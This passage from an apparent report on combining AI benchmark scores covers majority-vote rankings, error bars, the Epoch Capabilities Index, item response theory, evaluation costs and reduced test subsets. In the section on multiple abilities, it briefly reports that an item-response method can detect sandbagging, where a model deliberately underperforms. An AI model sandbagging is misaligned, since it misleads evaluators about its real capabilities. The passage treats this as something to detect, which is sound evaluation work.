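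Methods based on average rank avoid cycles, but as with the win rate, adding a model can change the order of the others. On world history questions, adding Llama 2 to 15 other models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, even though Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Cycles were uncommon across a wide range of combinations. Majority votes gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The high figure partly reflects the choice of metrics, because four of the six were nearly identical measures of accuracy. Rankings were always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but 80.84% were consistent with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, which is closer to a real conflict of goals. Most of the model sets were also small, and the patterns that rule out cycles were less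 common in larger sets.

The reply therefore shows that Arrow's theorem needn't prevent a sensible ranking, but it doesn't refute Zhang and Hardt's trade-off, because rankings were most consistent when the metrics measured nearly the same thing. The two studies also treat different things as votes, since one combines metrics within a subject and the other combines whole tests.

### Error bars and ties

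An index inherits the uncertainty of its tests. If their errors are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is:

SE = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + wₙ²SEₙ²)

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59% on the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. Treating each task as passed or failed gives a standard error of up to 5.9 points, which contributes 0.9 points to the index after multiplying by the test's 15% weight. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for CritPt v2, 0.7 for FrontierCode and 0.6 for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Together, these four tests give the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, before counting the other five.

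If two models had independent errors of this size, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The real figure is probably lower because both models attempt the same tasks. Even if it were half as large, Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would be about one standard error. The ranking is a reasonable best guess, but it doesn't establish which model is better.

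Arena reports this kind of uncertainty as a range of ranks. Each model has a unique rank based on its score, along with a best and a worst plausible rank:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Suppose A's interval runs from 1,490 to 1,510, B's from 1,486 to 1,502 and C's from 1,474 to 1,488. A could rank first or second, B anywhere from first to third, and C second or third. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank ranges overlap, so A and C are tied because both could rank second, even though A's whole interval lies above C's. The intervals are a better way to compare two particular models, and an interval for the difference is better still. For example, if two ratings have independent margins of 10 points each, the margin for their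 difference is about 14 points (√(10² + 10²)), so a gap of 15 is statistically significant even though the two intervals overlap.

An operator can also check a ranking by resampling, which means drawing a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and calculating the ranking again. When Gordienko and colleagues did this for cases with a consistent ranking, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, and the whole order stayed the same in 75.6%. An operator should be more confident about the winner than about the full order.

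Resampling questions can't show how a ranking would change with different tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* resampled HELM's 16 core scenarios and found that neighbouring top models switched places 22% of the time. Adding more questions to the same scenarios wouldn't have removed that uncertainty.

Tied scores also need a rule. If a tie counts as a win for neither model, a saturated test lowers the win rate of every model at the top. Counting a tie as half a win for each model avoids this. Gordienko and colleagues broke ties alphabetically, then repeated the analysis with reverse alphabetical and random tie-breaking to see whether the rule affected the results.

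### Missing scores

A platform rarely has every score for every model, and averaging the available scores can favor a model that has no score on a hard test. Suppose X scores 80% and 70% on two tests and has no score on a third, while Y scores 85%, 75% and 40%. X's average is 75% and Y's is 67%, so X ranks higher even though Y scored higher on both tests they shared.

If a model is missing a score on one test, the operator could compare models only on the tests they share, estimate the missing score or give no total. Estimates are useful for analysis, but readers may mistake them for measurements. A zero makes sense if the model attempted a task and failed to return an answer, but not if nobody ran the test. Item response theory can also handle incomplete results.

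Sebastian Raschka maintains an online gallery of language models and their architectures. On November 2, 2026, only 15 of its 110 entries had a total on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. He marks a category as unavailable if any of its scores is missing, keeps a reported zero as zero, and places models without a total last. If Artificial Analysis gives only an estimated total, he records the estimate.

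### Correlated tests

Tests that measure the same skill can give it more weight than the operator intended. If three of four equally weighted tests measure coding, coding counts for 75% of the average. The Artificial Analysis index limits this by weighting its four categories equally, but one skill can still affect scores in more than one category. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is in the coding category and Terminal-Bench-Science is in science, but both require a model to work at a command line through the same scaffold. Together they make up 25% of the index. A model's scores on the two can still differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scores only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

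An operator should therefore check how strongly test results correlate instead of relying on the tests' names. HELM groups its datasets by the skill they are supposed to measure, but results from datasets in the same group didn't agree more closely than results from different groups. Neighbouring top models also switched places less often when each dataset was treated separately (14% instead of 22%).

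A new test may add little to the ranking if its results correlate highly with those of existing tests. On HELM, models' rankings on the Long Context leaderboard had a correlation of 0.90 with their rankings on a general capabilities leaderboard. Someone who wants only a general ranking could probably do without the long-context results, but someone who needs a model for long documents can still use them to see how well it handles that work.

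Errors can also be correlated, in which case the usual formula gives a standard error that is too small. GPT-5.6 Luna grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 30% of the Artificial Analysis index. If it tends to misgrade one model's style of answer, the mistakes will shift all three scores in the same direction, and adding more questions won't cancel them out.

### One number or a profile

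A profile gives separate scores for different kinds of work. In Raschka's gallery, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tests. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same total but would be worse at knowledge work and score twice as high in science. An office and a laboratory should choose differently between the two models, but the total doesn't show the difference. A profile also avoids disputes over how to weight the categories, though the tests within each category still have to be weighted. Raschka's coding score, for instance, is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench 4.0.

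*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* advises operators to keep scores separate where possible, because combining scores for different abilities makes results less reliable. This is sound advice for choosing a model for a known purpose. But separate scores are harder to use when there are dozens of models, and most readers will combine them anyway, with weights they never state. Developers can also advertise whichever category they win. Publishing a formula for the combined score at least lets outsiders see the weights and recalculate the result with their own.

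Averaging many tests into a single number also makes it easier to detect broad differences in ability, such as the 26-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the best models with downloadable weights when version 5 launched. The standard error on Terminal-Bench-Science alone may be almost six points, while the part of the index's error calculated above is about 1.5. Changing the tests' weights by a few points could reverse the order of the top two models, but it would be very unlikely to reverse a 26-point gap.

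Publishing the total with the profile, the weights and the error bars serves both kinds of reader. When the leading models are too close or too different to rank, an operator can publish a shortlist instead. Gordienko and colleagues suggest first checking whether one model beats every other in a majority vote. If none does, the operator finds the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning data, 40 gave a consistent full ranking, and another 21 gave a clear winner but no consistent full ranking. In 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one model. A user who cares most about accuracy can then choose the most accurate model on the shortlist.

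## Placing models of different years on one scale

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a current model would score near the maximum on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, so neither run would be worth paying for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare such models using the tests that each shares with models released between them.

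### How overlapping results link models

In this invented example, two models have no test in common:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X (2022) | 60% | not run |
| Y (2024) | 90% | 20% |
| Z (2026) | not run | 60% |

X scores 60% on the old test and Z scores 60% on the new one, but the new test is much harder, since Y scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. We can measure the gap between X and Z by converting each score into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On the old test, Y's odds are 9 to 1, six times X's odds of 1.5 to 1. On the new test, Z's odds are 1.5 to 1, six times Y's odds of 1 to 4. If a lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every test, Z's odds are 36 times X's on either test, so X should score about 4% on the new test and Z about 98% on the old one.

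The Rasch model is the simplest form of item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties from a table of results.

Estimating ability with the Rasch model has little effect on the ranking when every AI model has taken the same test. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between estimated ability and average score on one dataset, and both measures ranked the models identically. The paper uses the Rasch model mainly to choose the most informative questions for each AI model, so that each needs to answer fewer.

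METR's time-horizon curve has the same form as the curve in item response theory. METR defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time people take to complete it, while item response theory infers difficulty from the models' own scores.

### Calculating the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 1. The expected score is:

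score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI calculates the index as follows:

1. It collects scores from its own tests and from outside sources.
2. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9, since scores near the ends carry little information. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores.
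3. It raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any above 0.999 to 0.999, because its statistical model can't handle exact zeros and ones.
4. Software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. It uses only the scores and knows nothing about release dates, developers or computing power.
5. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.
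6. It publishes each model's average estimate with a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the capability with 90% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

The fifth step is necessary because these estimates, like Bradley-Terry ratings, have no natural zero. They also have no natural unit, since doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The ECI therefore needs two anchors, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once defined the Celsius scale.

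The anchors have no error bars, and the intervals for all other models describe positions relative to them. The interval is 4.5 points wide for GPT-4.5, which lies between the anchors, and 12.4 points wide for LLaMA-65B, which is about 20 points below the lower anchor.

Epoch AI adopted this Bayesian version in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The software normally produces 4,000 plausible sets of values. If model A is ahead of model B in 3,200 of them, the probability that A is more capable is 80% under the Bayesian model's assumptions.

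### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

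For a model at 150, C − D is 4.6. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)) = 59%. (Epoch AI's slopes are rounded, so a reader who repeats the calculation for ARC-AGI at 140 will get 24% instead of 25%.)

The steep benchmark separates models near its difficulty well but saturates sooner. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. By the formula, models at 165 and 174 would score 98% and nearly 100% on ARC-AGI, but 83% and 91% on WeirdML. A platform therefore benefits from having both steep tests, to separate models of similar ability, and shallow ones, to link distant generations.

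Epoch AI also publishes these curves for its benchmarks, so readers can convert an abstract ECI value back into expected scores.

### How fast the frontier has moved

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (which funded the study), fitted an earlier version of the statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own consistent tests, and others from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

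The paper's scale sets WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. In data from 2023 onwards, the capability of models that set a record when they came out rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Including the sparser results from earlier years lowers the rate to 0.42.

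The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, allow a rough conversion to today's scale. They are 20 ECI points apart on that scale and 0.84 or 0.68 units apart in the paper, depending on which of two versions of Sonnet is meant. A rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 to 16 ECI points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the index rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. That suggests faster progress, but the comparison uses only two models and the method has changed. Bogaart and colleagues also say the new record is above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra models.

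The researchers combined the capabilities with estimates of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The evidence for that figure is thin. It depends on how capability grows with compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the plausible range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

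### Looking for an acceleration

A long series of capability estimates could show whether AI progress has sped up, for example because AI has begun to automate AI research. To test how quickly their method would detect this, Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capability grew steadily and then began to grow at least twice as fast. They gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, estimated the capabilities from those scores, and fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

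In simulations with moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when progress had not accelerated, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If 10 of 100 periods contained a real doubling and the method detected all of them, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. The researchers therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence.

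In the real data, the best breakpoint was April 2024. The rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024. According to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, Epoch AI has since argued that progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived.

The agreement with METR is weaker support than it seems. More than half of the benchmarks listed in the paper date from 2024 or later, and many of them test coding, mathematics or long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. METR's longer tasks also require many steps. If both scales came to depend more on what the newest models do best, both would show faster progress at about the same time even if general ability had not accelerated. The published results don't rule this out, since a real acceleration would look much the same.

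### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index v1 alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. It estimates the Progress Index with item response theory, using a method related to the ECI's, so that readers can compare models released years apart.

A saturated test has to be removed from the Intelligence Index, but the Progress Index can keep it. The Progress Index is built with item response theory, so the test's results still place older models on the scale and help to link them to newer ones.

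The Progress Index estimates capability from Artificial Analysis's own evaluations, while the ECI combines Epoch AI's results with many from other sources. Artificial Analysis therefore has more control over test conditions, though these have also changed over the years, as they did for Terminal-Bench. The ECI covers a wider range of tests, but their procedures vary more. Comparing the two is a useful check, because a jump that appears on only one may come from its choice of tests.

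Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots the Progress Index by developer, by country, and for open-weight and proprietary models. It shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, so part of an apparent gain may come from a more expensive setting. Other charts track the cost of reaching a fixed index level, which is the better measure for a buyer with a limited budget.

### Why an old model's score can change

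Refitting a scale like the ECI re-estimates every value, so a new benchmark can change the score of a model that nobody has tested in years. The anchors prevent the whole scale from shifting or stretching, but other models can still move relative to them. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older scores to their data, GPT-5 went from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62, which shrank the gap between them by 6%.

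New benchmarks are a likely cause of later revisions. When hardly any model does well on a test, all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. Later scores from better models fall in the middle of the range and correct the estimate.

The trend is steadier than the individual values. In 100 refits, each using a random selection of the benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. But these refits can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

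The scale also depends on how tasks are divided into benchmarks. If an operator split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count roughly twice as much, even though no model had answered a new question. Fitting the statistical model to individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks publish only total scores.

Perfect scores are also a problem because the capability they imply depends on how far Epoch AI lowers them. It lowers them to 0.999, which on ARC-AGI implies a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Lowering them to 0.99 would imply about 22 points. A model's other scores limit the effect on its total. Tim H (2026) criticised this part of the method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, less than two weeks after the Bayesian version appeared.

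### Missing and selected results

When two models are compared through a third, an error in the third model's score distorts the comparison, even if their own scores are correct. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose that a faulty harness lowered Y's score on the new test from 20% to 10%. Z's odds would then seem to be 13.5 times Y's instead of six times, and 81 times X's instead of 36 times.

Real scales have many links, which reduces the effect of any single mistake, but the links are unevenly spread. Most of the paper's data is from 2023 or later, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says coverage of smaller models is patchier because Epoch AI prioritizes frontier models. Errors also accumulate across links. If four consecutive links each have an independent standard error of two points, the distance between the ends has a standard error of four points (2 × √4).

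Two scales can share a formula without being comparable. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added many benchmarks of its own. Few results connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's version can't be read as a score on the public index.

Running older models on each new benchmark strengthens its links to earlier benchmarks and also provides controls. The best models to use are those that will score between about 10% and 90%.

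Developers can also bias the results by choosing which scores to publish. Suppose a model's scores on eight benchmarks vary randomly around its true level with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the developer publishes the best four. Those four will be about 3.6 percentage points too high on average. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 and scores near 50%, one ECI point corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points, so the model would gain about 1.5 ECI points.

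To look for such a bias, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with ten that none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest bias. It also counted a benchmark as reported even if only one developer had published a score on it. Epoch AI's own runs protect better against this bias because the developer doesn't decide whether readers see them.

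### Whether equal distances mean equal gains

Readers often use these scales to claim that one advance was bigger than another, or that progress is steady. Such claims are valid only if equal distances on the scale represent equal gains, which is a stronger requirement than ranking models correctly.

In the Rasch model, a lead of a given size multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every test. The ECI allows slopes to differ, so the factor is fixed for each benchmark but varies between them. A lead of 10 points multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML (e^0.8) and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI (e^2.1).

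The distances also depend on the researchers' choice of curve. With the ECI's S-shaped curve, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for almost twice as much capability as a rise from 50% to 60%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it counts for half as much. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and each explained about 86% to 87% of the variation in scores, so the data gave no good reason to prefer one. The choice matters less when the same models score near the middle of the curve on other benchmarks, but results are sparse and often don't include such scores.

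Defenders of the scale can cite its relationship with METR's time horizons. A straight line relates the paper's capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). According to that line, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons becoming 7.6 times as long each year, or doubling about every four months. The match shows that two different collections of tests give similar results. It can't show whether progress is linear or exponential, because the same progress is a straight line in ECI points and an exponential curve in hours. A straight-line match is also less surprising because METR's formula puts ability on a logarithmic scale.

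Popular impressions don't settle the matter either. In the fit that includes older data, GPT-4 scores about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the change seem gradual, or that the scores of early models are unreliable. A third possibility is that a unit represents different amounts of improvement at the two ends of the scale.

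Removing benchmarks from a scale can change the distances between models even when their order barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar capability scale to measure how fast the price of AI falls when quality is held constant. Its main estimate was a decline of 0.73 log points a year, which means that prices roughly halve each year. When Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, with agreement of 0.998, but the estimated rate of decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate.

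A shared scale can reasonably support the claim that one model is ahead of another if their uncertainty intervals are well apart. A claim that progress has doubled in speed needs more support, including a check that the change still appears with a different curve and a different selection of benchmarks.

### More than one kind of ability

Rating models with a single number means assuming that a better model is better at everything, apart from random variation. Ho and colleagues found systematic exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its capability and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for coding and Google DeepMind more for images.

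An earlier Epoch AI analysis by Greg Burnham found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly the general capability that the ECI measures. Models score high on the second if they are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Claude models often fit that pattern.

Adding more coding tests moves models that are strong at coding up a one-dimensional scale, a weakness the scale shares with an average of correlated tests.

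A multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and estimates how much each test depends on each of them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d)))

C₁ and C₂ might be a model's coding and vision abilities. The values a₁ and a₂ show how much the test requires of each, and d sets the test's overall difficulty. In this form, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. That suits some tasks better than others. For example, a model that can't read a diagram it has to reproduce won't be helped by excellent coding.

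Adding dimensions requires more data, and the scores don't determine what the dimensions mean. If a model has 4 for coding and 2 for vision, an analyst could instead give it 3 for general ability and 1 for a lean towards coding, and both descriptions would predict the same scores. With most of the table empty, an analyst may have to add assumptions to get a single answer, such as that each new model in a family is usually better than the last.

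Answers to individual questions provide much more data than benchmark totals. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models, which the researchers interpreted as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. A single safety score would not distinguish a model that refuses too much from one that tells the truth. The method could also detect simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and cases where a provider had changed the model behind an API. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* also examines benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure.

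### Rating the tasks instead

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) objects that a total score depends on the benchmark as well as the model, and that the factors statistical methods extract are hard to interpret. Its alternative, ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields. The researchers wrote a description of each level of demand from 0 to 5, and a language model used these descriptions to rate more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

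For most fields of knowledge, level 3 corresponds to high school, level 4 to an undergraduate course and level 5 to graduate study. A model's ability in a field is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, provided the questions don't require a higher level of any other ability. A model that scores 4 in natural science and 2 in spatial reasoning should therefore struggle with an undergraduate question about how a molecule folds, because of the spatial reasoning it requires.

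ADeLe avoids two of the ECI's problems. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores, because the difficulty ratings don't come from models' results. Readers can also look up what a score means, whereas an ECI of 150 means only "as capable as GPT-5". However, the levels may not be equally far apart, and mistakes by the model that rated the questions carry over into every score.

The method can also count a failure against the wrong ability. If a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in law, a model that fails because of weak legal knowledge still gets a failure on the mathematics scale. The first version of ADeLe covers only text, without tools or long agent tasks, and none of its questions is rated above level 5. Scores above 5 are extrapolations, so the scale is least reliable for the strongest models until someone writes and rates harder questions.

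## Paying for upkeep

A platform's operator has to pay experts to write harder questions, then pay to run every new model on them. These costs recur every year, whereas a benchmark paper incurs them once.

### Where the money goes

In 2022, HELM's original tests of 30 models cost about $100,000 in API fees and computing, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The fees for a single model ranged from $85 to $10,926. The table combines some of that article's figures for newer tests with current figures from Artificial Analysis.

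| Cost | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | Tokens and their price | $0.96 to $13.04 per Intelligence Index task among the ten leading models shown |
| Computing for environments | Length of each run and type of machine | About $2,700 to run MLE-bench once |
| Grading | Number of checks and choice of grader | $1,320 for one agent on PaperBench |
| Expert authors and reviewers | Hours per task and hourly pay | Over 40 hours per FrontierCode task |
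| Engineering | APIs, packages and scaffolds to keep working | Salaries, even in a year without new tests |
| Reruns after a change | Changed tasks, listed models and attempts | 360 runs if three tasks change and 40 models attempt each three times |

Of those ten models, GPT-6.1 Terra cost the least per task and Claude Fable 5.1 the most. Multiplying a model's cost per task by the number of runs can give the wrong total, because Artificial Analysis weights the cost per task by each benchmark's share of the index. It uses 6,252 runs to test one model at one effort setting, so multiplying would give about $62,800 for Claude Opus 5.5, at $10.04 per task. But AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond account for 4,000 of those runs and only 25% of the weight, and their questions are short. If each of those 4,000 runs cost 10 cents and every other run cost $13.35, the weighted average would still be $10.04,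 but the bill would be about $30,500.

Models that reason at length made testing more expensive. OpenAI's o1 cost $2,767 to test on seven benchmarks that Artificial Analysis ran, and it produced more than 44 million tokens, compared with about 5.5 million for GPT-4o, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*.

In some tests, computing for the environment is a large part of the cost. MLE-bench has agents train models for 75 past machine learning contests, with 24 hours on a rented GPU for each, or 1,800 GPU-hours in all. Using OpenAI's o1-preview roughly doubled the cost, to $5,500.

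Grading can cost more than running the agent. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine learning papers, and running an agent based on o1 cost about $8,000 in API fees. Grading cost $1,320 with o3-mini, a small model. With o1 as the grader, it would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total.

### A yearly budget

Consider an invented platform with these assumptions:

- The suite has 200 agent tasks, with three attempts at each, and 1,000 short questions, with one attempt at each.
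- The operator tests 40 new models a year, each at two effort settings.
- An agent run costs $3.00 for model use, $0.30 for the environment and $0.20 for grading. A short question costs $0.05 in all.
- Twice a year, the maintainers make major changes to 20 agent tasks and rerun them on 20 models at both settings.
- Experts write 50 replacement agent tasks at 40 hours each and spend another 500 hours on review and repair, at $100 an hour.
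- Two engineers cost $200,000 each, including overheads.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model use, agent tasks | 48,000 runs × $3.00 | $144,000 |
| Environments | 48,000 runs × $0.30 | $14,400 |
| Grading | 48,000 runs × $0.20 | $9,600 |
| Short questions | 80,000 answers × $0.05 | $4,000 |
| Reruns | 4,800 runs × $3.50 | $16,800 |
| Expert authors | 2,000 hours × $100 | $200,000 |
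| Expert reviewers | 500 hours × $100 | $50,000 |
| Engineers | 2 × $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $838,800 |

On these assumptions, people account for more than three-quarters of the budget. The price of a run is the least certain figure. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median of $3.26 per task for HAL's runs of a small version of SWE-bench Verified, with a range of $0.08 to $32.00. If model use cost $10 per agent run instead of $3, the first four rows would total $508,000 instead of $172,000.

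Those four rows also grow quickly with the size of the programme, because the factors multiply:

| Change | Cost of testing new models |
|---|---|
| None | $172,000 |
| 80 models instead of 40 | $344,000 |
| Four effort settings instead of two | $344,000 |
| Five attempts instead of three | $284,000 |
| 400 agent tasks instead of 200 | $340,000 |
| All four changes | $2,256,000 |

The extra 200 tasks would also take 8,000 hours to write, at a one-time cost of $800,000.

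The table is based on equal costs for all effort settings, which is rarely the case. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about ten times as much per index task at maximum effort as at low effort, so skipping the low setting would save only about 9% of the cost of testing both.

Running a test several times is expensive but can reveal weaknesses that a single run misses. On τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs. Running the original HAL study eight times would raise its cost from about $40,000 to $320,000.

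An operator could save money by limiting each agent's compute, but this can lower the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

Operators can also wait for prices to fall. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. But operators who wait learn what a model can do only once many people can afford to use it, which is too late for a test meant to give early warning.

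### Small representative subsets

Models that answer one MMLU question correctly tend to answer certain others correctly too, so many of the test's 14,000 questions add little information. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated a model's MMLU score from only 100 questions:

1. They collected the answers of models that had already taken the whole test.
2. They fitted an item response theory model to those answers and grouped questions that were similar in difficulty and in the abilities they required.
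3. They chose the most typical question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. A question that stood for 280 of the 14,000 would count for 2%.
4. They ran new models on the chosen questions and used the fitted model to improve the estimate of the full score.

The estimates were within 1.9 percentage points of the true scores on average. With 100 random questions and a true score of 70%, the average error would be about 3.7 points, and matching the method's accuracy would take roughly 370 questions. An error of two points is acceptable for checking a model during training but too large for ranking two leading models that are one point apart.

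The 1.9-point figure comes from models released within about three weeks of one another, so it is weak evidence about later generations. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that patterns of right and wrong answers can change over time, and that grouping questions by these patterns can be unreliable for models specialised in one field.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) select questions that are informative about the total score and don't duplicate one another, then use regression to predict the total. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this method predicted scores more accurately than older methods. It performed poorly when results from only a few earlier models were available, as when a platform has just added a test.

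Agent tests offer smaller savings. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates a possible reduction of 100 to 200 times for static tests and 2 to 3.5 times for agent tests, which have fewer tasks to begin with. Ndzomga's rule is to run new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show differences between agents.

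Across seven benchmarks, this rule cut the number of tasks by 63%, from 1,006 to 373. On the six with cost data, it would save a median of about $447 out of $723 per agent. The shortened tests ranked agents in close to the same order as the full tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 for scaffolds that were not used to choose the tasks.

Predicted scores lost more accuracy than predicted rankings when agents used unfamiliar scaffolds. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 90% under the easiest conditions to 65% for unfamiliar scaffolds. The predictions still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. On a leaderboard of 40 agents, about 78 of the 780 pairs would be in the wrong order, probably mostly pairs with similar scores, which readers most need help telling apart.

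A much stronger model can make the subset useless. Suppose a test has 25 easy tasks, 50 of medium difficulty and 25 hard ones, and the operator keeps only the medium ones. Two new models each pass all the easy tasks and 48 of the medium ones, but one passes 20 hard tasks and the other passes five. Both score 96% on the subset, but they score 93% and 78% on the full test.

Ndzomga therefore advises operators to rerun the whole test after a sudden rise in scores and occasionally at other times, and to choose new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold is lenient, since the method normally achieves more than 0.9. Operators also have to run the first five to ten agents on every task. The rule doesn't work for every test; SciCode, for example, had only four suitable tasks out of 65.

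### Choosing the next question from the last answer

A fixed subset gives weak and strong models the same questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapted a technique from computerised school tests, in which a right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

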